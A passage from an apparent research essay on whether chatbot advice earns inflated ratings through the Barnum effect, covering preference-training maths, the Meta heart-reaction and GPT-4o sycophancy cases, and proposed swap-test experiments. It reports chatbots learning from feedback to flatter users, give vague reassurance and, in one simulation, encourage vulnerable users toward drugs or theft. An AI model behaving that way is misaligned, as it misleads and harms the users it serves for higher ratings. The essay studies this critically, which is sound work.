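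### Affirmation is not generality

All this evidence concerns approval of the user, but a typical Barnum statement is also general. GPT-4o's reply about the rubbish was affirming but so specific that hardly anyone else could have used it, whereas "Part of you values stability" is general but not affirming. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval of the same conduct in the same conflict, so both answers were about equally specific. Their experiments therefore show that affirmation raises ratings compared with disapproval, but they can't show whether vague wording also raises ratings.

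Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot may have made fewer Barnum statements as well as offering less validation. A program that removes validating language from an answer would probably delete "It makes sense that you feel torn", which is also a Barnum statement. Some of the difference in how understood people felt could therefore be due to the Barnum effect. Testing this would require comparing an affirming answer that refers only to the user's particular circumstances with an affirming answer that would suit anybody.

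ELEPHANT's categories also overlap with generality. Hedged language is often vague, and the invented reply about quitting a job, which suggests picturing the life you want, offers little beyond coping and reflection. But ELEPHANT does not check whether an answer would have suited someone else equally well. Some hedged answers are full of personal detail, and blunt advice such as "End it" can apply to thousands of relationships.

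One comparison in Luettgau and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing whether it matters how general advice is. The researchers told half of the advice-giving chatbots that good advice is "specific, tailored to the problem, and often repeatable", and listed generic suggestions as something to avoid. The other half could give any kind of advice, as a good friend would. People in the two groups were equally likely to follow the advice and to say that it had made them feel better, and their well-being did not differ.

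This comparison was a weak test, though it might have shown whether people preferred general advice for its own sake or whether specific advice worked much better. The second group of chatbots were not told to be vague, and they had information about the user's problem. The instructions made the answers about 42 words longer but barely changed how much advice they contained. Advice can also be actionable without being tailored to the user. For example, "go to bed at ten every night" is specific, but it would suit almost anyone who sleeps badly.

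### Is feeling understood a benefit in itself?

One could object that these researchers are using the wrong standard. If a person brings a quarrel or a bad week to a chatbot mainly to be understood, and the answer achieves that, it doesn't matter that their well-being is back to its earlier level three weeks later. People don't usually consider a friend's sympathy worthless because its effects wore off within a month.

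Ibrahim and colleagues cite research that links feeling understood by other people to wider benefits, including greater intellectual humility. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues suggest that consulting an oracle helps people mainly because they have to put their question into words and then notice how they react to an ambiguous reply. This argument applies even to general answers. When a coin toss decides a matter, for example, people's disappointment or relief can show them what they already wanted. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study in which users found an AI system's inferences about them a useful prompt for self-reflection, whether or not the inferences were accurate.

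On this view, a vague reply might be better than a precise one. A user who reads "Part of you values stability, and part of you is ready for something more" may notice which half they were hoping for. "Resign in March" gives them less to think about. Cheng and colleagues worry that chatbots lose this advantage of the old oracles because their answers are so specific and confident. They also point out that what a visitor wants to hear doesn't influence an oracle, whereas a sycophantic model may present the user's own leanings as advice.

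The argument depends on how people use the reply, because its accuracy matters a great deal if they treat it as a verdict but hardly at all if they use it to prompt their own thinking. Cheng and colleagues counted oracle-like requests, which by definition ask for a verdict, and found that people who talked to sycophantic or biased models made more of them. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, three quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem said they later followed the advice.

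The trials so far give the argument only limited support. Affirmation made people feel better after each conversation, a real but brief benefit. It did not bring the wider benefits that studies have linked to being understood by other people. But Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where approval was likely to be bad for the user. A trial on grief, or on illnesses that advice cannot cure, might turn out differently, because understanding may be most of what anyone can offer in those cases.

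Stronger evidence would come from a trial that gave everyone the same recommendations but gave one group additional sentences that made them feel understood. If that group slept better weeks later, were more at peace with a decision or had finally made one, their higher ratings would reflect a benefit from the answer. The trial would also need a third group that received only the additional sentences, to find out whether the recommendations added anything.

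Telling some participants afterwards that everyone had received the same sentences would test whether their comfort depended on a false belief about how well the chatbot had understood them. The comfort might survive, since a coin toss can help people who know that the result isn't based on anything about them. If it vanished, that would suggest users had been rating an understanding they never received.

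## How inflated ratings enter training data and evaluations

If general answers earn higher ratings than their advice deserves, training a chatbot on those ratings will tend to make it give general answers more often. The standard mathematics of preference training shows that this change can be much larger than the bias in the ratings.

### A worked example

Many reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, and the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

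P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Raters choose A half the time when the scores are equal, 73 percent of the time when A leads by 1, and 88 percent of the time when it leads by 2.

To represent the Barnum effect, split each score into the quality of the advice and a felt-fit bonus, which is the extra credit raters give an answer because it seems to suit them. Suppose a user who feels stuck in a job has also mentioned an offer from another firm that lapses on Friday. One answer is the general reply about valuing stability and being ready for something more. The other drily tells the user to ask the firm for another week. These scores are invented:

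| Answer | Quality | Felt-fit bonus | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Specific | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The general answer leads by 0.3, so raters choose it 57 percent of the time. If they judged quality alone, it would trail by 0.5 and they would choose it 38 percent of the time.

Engineers then fit a reward model to these choices. With enough data, the model will score the general answer 0.3 higher than the specific one. It can't separate quality from the bonus, because a general answer that really was 0.3 better would have produced the same choices.

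Finally, the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known ideal solution, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/penalty) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often and the penalty strength is 0.1. The general answer's lead of 0.3 multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20, so the chatbot now gives it about 95 percent of the time. If raters had judged quality alone, the chatbot would have given it less than 1 percent of the time.

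The strength of the penalty determines how much training amplifies the raters' preference. With a penalty of 0.3 the chatbot would give the general answer 73 percent of the time, and with a penalty of 1 it would match the raters' 57 percent. The result also depends on how often the original model gave the general answer. If it did so only one time in ten, a penalty of 0.1 would raise that to 69 percent, and if it never did, this kind of training could not introduce the answer.

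Engineers can get a similar result without a penalty by having the chatbot write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the example, the highest-scoring of four answers is the general one unless all four are specific, so the chatbot would give the general answer 94 percent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues developed their theory to explain sycophancy, but part of it applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, including generality. They prove that training makes the trait more common exactly when the average of e^(score/penalty) is higher among answers with the trait than among answers without it. The proof assumes an ideal training procedure. In practice, reward models learn from limited data and training stops early, so the 95 percent figure is an illustration of the mechanism, not a prediction about any chatbot.

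### Why more raters do not remove the bias

If 100 people compare the two answers, the share who choose the general one will typically be within about five percentage points of 57 percent. With 10,000 people, it will typically be within half a point. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not move it towards 38 percent, because averaging removes errors that point in different directions and the felt-fit bonus pushes people the same way.

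The Barnum effect can influence a chatbot's training even if most raters are immune to it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a different bias. They suspect that annotators who spend long periods reading distressing material come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They have not measured this, but their calculation applies to any bias that raters share. If a fifth of judgements become 15 percentage points more likely to favour one answer, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points. A rise from 50 to 53 percent gives that answer a reward 0.12 higher than the alternative's. If the chatbot initially gives both answers equally often, and the penalty for departing from its original behaviour has a coefficient of 0.1, it would then give the favoured answer 77 percent of the time.

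Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who work under the same conditions provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This makes the measured preference less certain but doesn't change the average shift.

The felt-fit bonus affects a paired comparison when one answer gets more of it than the other. Equal generosity to all answers does not. For example, if a rater adds 2 points to each answer, the difference between them stays the same.

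A thumbs-up rating applies to a single answer, so it doesn't separate the answer's quality from the rater's generosity. If people who want comfort give a thumbs-up more readily than people who want help with a spreadsheet, a reward model trained on their ratings may score the comforting style too high.

The bonus does no harm when both answers are equally general. If each gets a bonus of 1.0, the bonuses cancel and raters choose the worse answer 38 percent of the time, as they would on quality alone. The bonus also does little harm when the answer that feels more fitting is better. For example, a reply that mentions the user's deadline might get a larger bonus than a stock phrase, which would strengthen raters' preference for the better advice.

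A few excellent specific answers can also outweigh many mediocre ones. Shapira and colleagues show that when training is light, the direction of change depends on the average log odds of winning, so rare, heavy defeats can outweigh frequent narrow wins. Suppose the general answer beats nine out of ten specific answers 57 percent of the time, but wins only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which spots the Friday deadline. Its average log odds are 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.19, so training would make general answers less common. The Barnum effect is therefore less of a risk for a company whose chatbot sometimes gives unmistakably good specific advice.

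### What reward models have learned from human choices

Researchers have looked for biases of this kind in real preference data, but mostly for a bias toward agreement with the user. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how each feature affected the chance that people had preferred an answer.

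Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify even an effect of that size. With the penalty in the worked example, a preference of 56 to 44 would lead the chatbot to give the favoured answer 92 percent of the time.

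Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, which made the test severe. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the persuasive answer 45 percent of the time.

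Human raters also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to recognise. These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. Their mistakes suggest that people sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer because it is convincing, even when they are not seeking approval.

Training against this reward model increased only some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2. As training went on, the chatbot became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers sampled several answers from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, some forms of sycophancy became less common. A bias in the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee the same bias in the chatbot, since the reward model also favours other things, including truthfulness.

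Shapira and colleagues later tested whether the direction of a reward model's bias predicts how selecting high-scoring answers affects sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

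Preference data may not be the only source of such behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every version with further training dropped answers when the user objected, but models trained only to predict text rarely did. That further training begins with examples of good answers, before any preference data comes in. If those examples contain phrases like "It makes sense that you feel torn", a chatbot could learn to make Barnum statements even if nobody had rated them highly.

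Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on generality in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite answers to 100 questions about language technology, replacing a few concrete claims in each with many broad ones. When people and reward models compared the two versions, the reward models picked the vague one much more often than people did, and their choices differed from those of the majority of human raters on over half of the pairs.

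This result partly counts against the idea that people reward vagueness. But a vague answer about language technology doesn't describe its reader, so it gives the reader no reason to feel understood. The same raters might respond differently to vague remarks about their own lives.

The experiment also points to another way that training could make advice more general. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false, and that reward models then exaggerate this pattern. Training could therefore make a chatbot vaguer even if its users did not prefer vague advice. Finding that its advice became more general after training would not be enough to show that the Barnum effect was the cause.

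### Training on users' own reactions

The Barnum effect should matter most when people rate advice they requested themselves, because the advice's remarks about the user are not about any other rater. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture, but did not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, since those people share whatever mistaken beliefs the prompts contain.

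*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points to another reason user ratings are easier to exploit than annotators' ratings. A conversation contains information about the user who will rate it, so a model can learn to treat different users differently. The model usually has no information about an outside annotator, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general.

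Williams and colleagues trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft, and only 2 percent of them gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encourage them, but still gave everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

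Barnum statements work on nearly everyone without such targeting, so a model could presumably learn to use them more easily. But the 2024 work used simulated users, so it shows only what could happen if some people rated answers this way. Companies have since described what happened when they trained models on real users' reactions.

#### Meta and the heart button

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, called a Love reaction, and they do this for about one answer in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then compared two new versions of the chatbot trained with hearts to one trained without them, using at least a million real prompts for each version.

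The version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7 percent more of them, and the version that gave them a larger weight received 28 percent more, a rise from about 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, fell by 4 percent in the first version and 16 percent in the second. Han and colleagues consider the first version a good balance.

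The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but the answers did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often add a heart as they end a conversation, and the more heavily trained version learned to end conversations unprompted. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn.

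A farewell resembles a Barnum statement in that it fits almost any conversation. An example in Han and colleagues' appendix resembles one more closely. A user said that their day was going badly, and the original chatbot sympathised and asked what was on their mind. The answer that scored higher for predicted hearts did not end with that question. It added that "tough times are temporary, and things can improve" and offered resources. This reassurance would suit almost any trouble, whereas the question could have drawn out details of the user's own. Han and colleagues chose the example to illustrate large differences in score, so it can't show how often this happened. Overall, both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, though many of these were presumably stock offers of further help.

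#### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings from the update.

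OpenAI's automated tests of the update before release generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user results, a decision it later called wrong.

The worked example shows how a chatbot can do better in a user test after a change that makes its answers worse. Before training, the chatbot gives the two answers equally often, so its average score is 0.85 and its average quality is 0.25. After training, it gives the general answer 95 percent of the time, which raises its average score to 0.99 but lowers its average quality to 0.02. Users who test the chatbot will report an improvement if they have the same bias as the users whose ratings trained it.

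In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it added that it would block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. Ryan Lowe, who had worked at OpenAI, said in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

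In December 2025 Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that, besides thumbs ratings, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the choices for later updates because the model was so popular, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

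Companies rely on such data to different degrees. Meta's chatbot characters, for example, learned mainly from trained annotators. These accounts describe particular products at particular times, so they don't show how much user ratings influence today's leading chatbots.

#### Where the Barnum effect might come in

The Meta and OpenAI cases are good evidence that training on user ratings can change a chatbot's answers, since both companies changed a working chatbot partly by rewarding what users liked. But the changes they describe concern sycophancy and style, and neither company reported whether the new answers would have suited other users equally well. Any contribution from the Barnum effect is therefore inferred rather than observed.

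The inference has some support. A reward model learns from whatever raises ratings, whether or not engineers have a name for it. Hearts increased most in conversations about people's feelings and relationships, which are best suited to Barnum statements. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier.

However, flattery and cheerfulness could explain everything that the companies saw. GPT-4o's users may have liked being told that their particular plan was brilliant, which is sycophantic but too specific to be a Barnum statement. The existing research on sycophancy can't settle the matter. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of that research, found that researchers do not evaluate how people perceive the answers. The Barnum effect depends on how people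 perceive a statement, so measuring only what a chatbot writes will not detect it.

### Satisfaction scores and leaderboards

Companies also use ratings when deciding which model to release, and customers use them when deciding which to buy. If users rate advice higher because it feels like it fits them, the inflated ratings can distort these decisions even if nobody trains on them.

In a satisfaction survey, each user typically rates one version of a chatbot, and the company compares the averages. Random assignment gives each version about the same mix of generous and harsh raters. It doesn't balance out the higher ratings users give when general advice feels personal, because that increase comes from the answers. A version that gives more general advice would have an advantage in every survey, however many people took part. Users' expectations can also change the average, for instance if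 the company advertises one version as smarter.

Companies sometimes predict ratings instead of surveying users. Han and colleagues used their reward model for hearts to score the answers of ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users had actually given. They recommend using the predictions to block releases that users would like less, together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The separate checks are essential because they found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

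Measuring satisfaction over a longer period might help, as OpenAI hoped, because users have time to find out whether the advice worked, but this depends on the measure. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to use the chatbot in the following week. The odds of returning were 8 percent higher for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of answers that received a heart. But people may come back because they feel understood. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, even when outside judges thought they were in the wrong. A company that replaces thumbs ratings with return visits may therefore measure the same bias over a longer period.

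Public leaderboards work more like preference data. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on a chess rating scale, where a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten votes for every one it loses. If one model always gave the general answer in the worked example and another always gave the specific one, the general model would lead by 52 points on requests for advice, although it would trail by 87 if visitors voted on quality alone.

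The effect on an overall ranking would be much smaller, because visitors also ask about code, mathematics and facts. If one prompt in ten asked for personal advice and the models were otherwise equal, the general model would lead by about 5 points. A separate ranking for advice or emotional support would show the full 52-point lead. Some visitors also type questions just to test the models, and without a real dilemma they have less reason to feel understood.

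Style already affects human comparisons of answers. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. Some of this preference may be deserved, because lists can be easier to read. The researchers also cite *Does Style Matter?*, an analysis of Chatbot Arena that tried to separate style from substance in the votes. This kind of analysis relies on features a program can count, such as length or the number of headings. Those counts don't show whether an answer would have suited someone else, so adjusting for style would leave most of the boost in ratings that an answer gets from feeling personal.

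Replacing human voters with AI judges would remove the Barnum effect in the strict sense, because the answers don't describe the judge, but it wouldn't necessarily produce better rankings. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared neutral answers with versions that agreed effusively with the user, people chose the effusive version about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. The AI judges also chose vague answers more often than people did.

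## Study designs and rating methods that separate felt fit from quality

Ordinary ratings can't show how much of a score reflects the quality of the advice and how much reflects the reader's feeling that it fits. To separate the two, researchers have to change whose problem an answer addresses, or whose problem readers believe it addresses, and keep everything else the same.

### The swap test

For chatbot advice, a swap test, in which people rate their own answer and someone else's blind, could work like this:

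1. Researchers recruit people who have a real decision to make and pair those with similar problems. Priya and Tom, for example, both feel stuck in their jobs and wonder whether to leave. Priya has an offer from another firm that lapses on Friday. Tom has no savings and a child whose medical care depends on his employer's insurance.
2. Priya and Tom each describe their situation to the same chatbot. The researchers collect the replies before either of them can read one.
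3. Both of them read both replies, in random order and with nothing to show who asked for which.
4. They rate how well each reply suits them and, separately, how useful it is.
5. The researchers subtract each person's rating of the other reply from the rating of their own, and average the two differences.

The averaging matters because one reply may be better than the other. Suppose Priya gives her own reply 6 and Tom's 4, a difference of 2, while Tom gives his own reply 5 and Priya's 6, a difference of −1. Both prefer Priya's reply. Its general appeal raises her difference and lowers his by the same amount, so it cancels in the average, which is 0.5. Each rater's overall generosity cancels too. The remaining 0.5 is the extra credit they give, on average, to a reply for matching their own situation.

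If a chatbot tells everyone that they value stability but want something more, people might rate their own replies 5.8 on average and replies written for others 5.7. Almost none of their approval would then depend on the reply being written for them. This would not show that the ratings were inflated, because "line up another job first" may be good advice for two different people. To show inflation, experts would also have to score each reply for each person and give lower scores than the users did.

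A large difference needs the same check. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that giving models a profile of the user raised their rate of inappropriate agreement by about 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question. A profile of somebody else raised it by only 0.35 points, which was not significant. A chatbot that told each user what they wanted to hear could therefore do well in a swap test without giving good advice.

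The test needs fewer people than a comparison of separate groups because each person rates both replies. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 200 people can detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation four times out of five. Small samples are a problem in this kind of research. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 14 of 23 people picked their own profile over its opposite, but a significant result required at least 17.

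### The nearest existing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a swap test of chatbot advice. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) reports the nearest experiment, which concerns marketing. In it, 331 online workers completed personality and creativity tests and answered a chatbot's questions about how they work. They then wrote a campaign for a fictional company selling lab-grown steak, with help from an AI assistant. The assistant had the person's own profile in one group, another participant's profile in a second group of 101 people, and no profile in the rest.

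Afterwards, everyone answered yes or no to the question "Did the system seem tailored to your specific needs or preferences?" About 90 percent said yes both when the system used their own profile and when it used a stranger's, compared with 72.4 percent when it used no profile.

People who felt that an assistant using a stranger's profile suited them may well have been right, so this may not be the Barnum effect. The participants' real profiles and the ones the researchers swapped in had an average similarity in meaning of 0.88, where 1 is identical. The assistants' replies in the two groups also overlapped so much that a statistical test did not distinguish them. Both kinds of profile improved the campaigns by about the same amount, 0.59 and 0.56 points on a ten-point scale.

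Of the participants whose assistant had no profile, 72.4 percent still thought it was tailored to them. They had all just been interviewed about themselves, which gave them a reason to expect tailoring. But the assistant was also instructed to match their way of thinking, so it may have adapted somewhat during the conversation. Each participant used only one assistant, so the experiment can't show how anyone would have rated their own assistant against another participant's.

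Researchers have tested swapped user profiles more often with AI judges than with users. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that chatbots wrote with and without a user's profile, on 1,000 requests adapted from the logs of a Chinese assistant. A judge without a profile preferred the reply written without one 62.5 percent of the time. Giving the judge the user's true profile lowered that share to 54.8 percent. Scrambling the profile made that drop 57 percent smaller.

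Hong and colleagues conclude that the match between user and profile caused the difference. The match evidently caused a good part of it, but 43 percent of the shift remained when the details were wrong. The profiles recorded only broad details, such as an age band, a region and how expensive the user's phone was, so a scrambled profile would often have been partly right. A judge model also can't feel flattered, so the result tests the judge and doesn't show how the users would have rated the replies.

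### How close the pairs should be

How to interpret a swap test depends on how similar the paired users' situations are. If Priya's partner also had an offer that expired on Friday, the two replies should be interchangeable, and equal ratings would not show that the chatbot was being vague. If her partner had asked how to get a baby to sleep, Priya would rate even the vaguest career advice above the reply he received, and the difference would show only that the chatbot had stayed on topic.

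The most useful pairs of users ask the same question but differ in a fact that should change the advice. Priya has an offer and Tom doesn't, so advice to request a week's extension could help only her. If they rate each other's replies as highly as their own, either the replies ignored this difference or Priya and Tom didn't notice that the other person's reply suited them less. Experts can determine which by judging whether the replies would serve both people equally well.

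Researchers could also vary how much a participant's situation differs from that of the person a reply was written for. Each participant would rate three replies: one for someone with the same question and similar circumstances, one for someone with the same question and different circumstances, and one for someone with another problem in the same area of life. Ratings of a well-tailored reply should fall steadily as the difference grows, while ratings of a Barnum reply should stay high until the topic changes. *Less Is Personal* (2026) used similar graded controls for AI profiles, replacing a user's records with closely matched records from someone else, a random user's records, or another person's entire profile.

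### Details that give the source away

Priya will recognise a reply as the one written for her if it mentions an offer that expires on Friday. Removing the deadline would keep her from knowing which reply is hers, but it would also make the advice worse.

Researchers can sensibly remove details that identify the user without affecting the advice, and keep those that do affect it. In Priya's case, they would remove her name, her city and any phrase copied from her message, but keep the deadline. They should edit both replies to the same extent, or the more heavily edited one may read oddly. Bharadwaj and colleagues faced a similar problem when they made answers vaguer. They had a model rewrite each answer to add vagueness and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions in a comparison had been rewritten.

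Another option is to insert the user's details into advice written for someone else. Priya would read Tom's reply with her own job title and years of service in it. If she rates it as highly as her own reply, her ratings reflect the personal details rather than the advice.

Researchers can ask people at the end which reply they think was theirs, but shouldn't simply drop those who guess correctly. Some will have done so because the reply suited them, and dropping them would discard evidence of the real fit that the test is meant to detect.

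### Crossing personalisation with the claim of it

A swap test conceals whose reply is whose, but users of a real chatbot usually think the reply is for them. To measure how much that belief adds, researchers can vary the text and the claim independently. Half the participants get a reply that uses their circumstances and half get a general one. Within each half, the researchers tell some people that the chatbot personalised the reply and make no such claim to the others. Invented averages on a 7-point scale show how to read the results:

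| | Said to be personalised | No claim |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised reply | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| General reply | 5.7 | 4.9 |

The claim raises ratings by 0.8 in both rows, which is the label effect. Personalisation itself raises them by 0.3 in both columns. If a company replaced its general chatbot with a personalised one and advertised it as such, ratings would rise from 4.9 to 6.0. The company might credit the new technology with all 1.1 points, although 0.8 of them would come from the announcement. A general reply with a false claim attached (5.7) would also be rated higher than a personalised reply without one (5.2).

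An effect as small as 0.3 is plausible. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot had learned from each participant's own earlier ratings, and another from everyone's ratings pooled. The individual version scored only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), people judged personalised replies no better than generic ones in 54.6 percent of cases.

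Ratings can also miss an effect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that advice based on people's personal context changed their decisions and made them feel more influenced (5.20 versus 4.46), but did not detectably change their ratings of its quality. A crossed experiment should therefore record what people decide to do as well as how they rate the reply.

The label effect may differ from text to text. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes an experiment in which 100 people read answers from doctors and from AI under randomly assigned labels. The label "Doctor" made accurate AI answers seem more trustworthy but made no detectable difference to inaccurate ones. A claim of personalisation might similarly have more effect on replies that contain something personal to the reader.

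Experiments on how people rate AI tools already include most parts of this design. Kosch and colleagues varied only the claim and detected no effect on people's error rate. Morabito and colleagues varied the model and its description, and participants had to pass a short quiz on the description before starting. However, the descriptions didn't say whether the answers were personal.

#### How many people it takes

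If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the personalisation effect of 0.3 points is a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.2). An experiment with two groups needs about 390 people per group to detect an effect of this size four times out of five (80 percent power). Detecting the label effect of 0.8 points takes fewer than 60 per group. An experiment of that smaller size would usually detect the label effect but would detect the personalisation effect less than one time in five, so researchers might conclude that only the label mattered.

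The crossed design uses participants efficiently because everyone counts in both comparisons. About 780 people, or 195 in each of the four cells, would be enough to detect both effects. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between the label's effects on the two texts would take about four times as many people.

#### What "no claim" means in a chat

A chat reply already seems to be written for the asker, so even the people in the "no claim" column have received a weak claim that the reply is personal. The 0.8 therefore understates how much this belief affects ratings. In a better comparison, researchers would tell some people outright that everyone who asks this question gets the same standard reply.

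Some of these statements would be false, so an ethics committee would have to approve the deception and the researchers would have to explain it afterwards. Both steps are particularly important when people are deciding whether to resign. The researchers could avoid most of the risk by studying decisions that are weeks away and having an expert check every reply for harmful advice before participants see it.

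The two texts also need to match in length, warmth and agreement with the user, because any of these could cause a difference between the rows. A third row, with a reply personalised to somebody else, would help separate the benefit of the right details from the effect of having any details at all.

### Scoring how general an answer is

All of these designs need a way to tell general replies from specific ones. Researchers have often had an AI judge make a yes-or-no decision. *PGMem* (2026), for instance, has its judge decide whether a reply is tailored or "could be given to anyone" asking the same question. But generality is a matter of degree, so the share of other users a sentence would suit is a more informative score.

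To calculate it, take a reply to Priya and the messages of 50 other people who asked about leaving a job. For each sentence, judge whether it would suit each of those people, and then whether it suits Priya. Subtracting the share for the others from the score for Priya gives a rough measure of the sentence's real fit. These numbers are invented:

| Sentence | Suits Priya | Share of others it suits | Difference |
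|---|---|---|---|
| "Part of you values stability." | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| "Look at your finances." | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| "Ask the firm for another week." | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| "Your father's disapproval is holding you back." | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

The chatbot made up the last sentence. It suits hardly anyone, so a score that counted only the other users would rate it as highly specific. The judgement about Priya exposes it. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) warns an AI judge against the opposite mistake, instructing it that a reply "fully compatible with the user can still be generic".

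The comparison group has to be people with a similar question. Measured against all users, "look at your finances" would seem specific, because most of them are asking about recipes or spreadsheets. The reply also needs a score as a whole, because scores for single sentences miss how they combine. If five unrelated sentences each suit 80 percent of people, all five together suit only about a third. A low score for real fit is not a reason to delete a sentence, since Priya probably should look at her finances.

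#### Checking the scores against people

Fifty comparisons per sentence soon add up to too many for human judges, so an AI model would have to make most of them. Researchers can check the model on a few hundred sentence-user pairs by having at least two people judge each pair without seeing the model's answer.

Outside raters should read a written account of another person's situation and judge whether the sentence suits that person. Asking other users "Does this suit you?" would invite the Barnum effect, which the score is supposed to detect. Because outsiders don't know what the account leaves out, the researchers should also ask Priya about factual claims, such as the one about her father.

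Simple percentages of agreement can mislead. If nine in ten pairs are a match, a model that always answers "yes" will agree with a perfect human judge 90 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore correct for chance and compare the result with the agreement between human judges, which may itself be modest. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge's ranking of how deeply replies were personalised agreed with human rankings 76.1 percent of the time, about as well as people agreed with each other, but this check covered only 40 replies.

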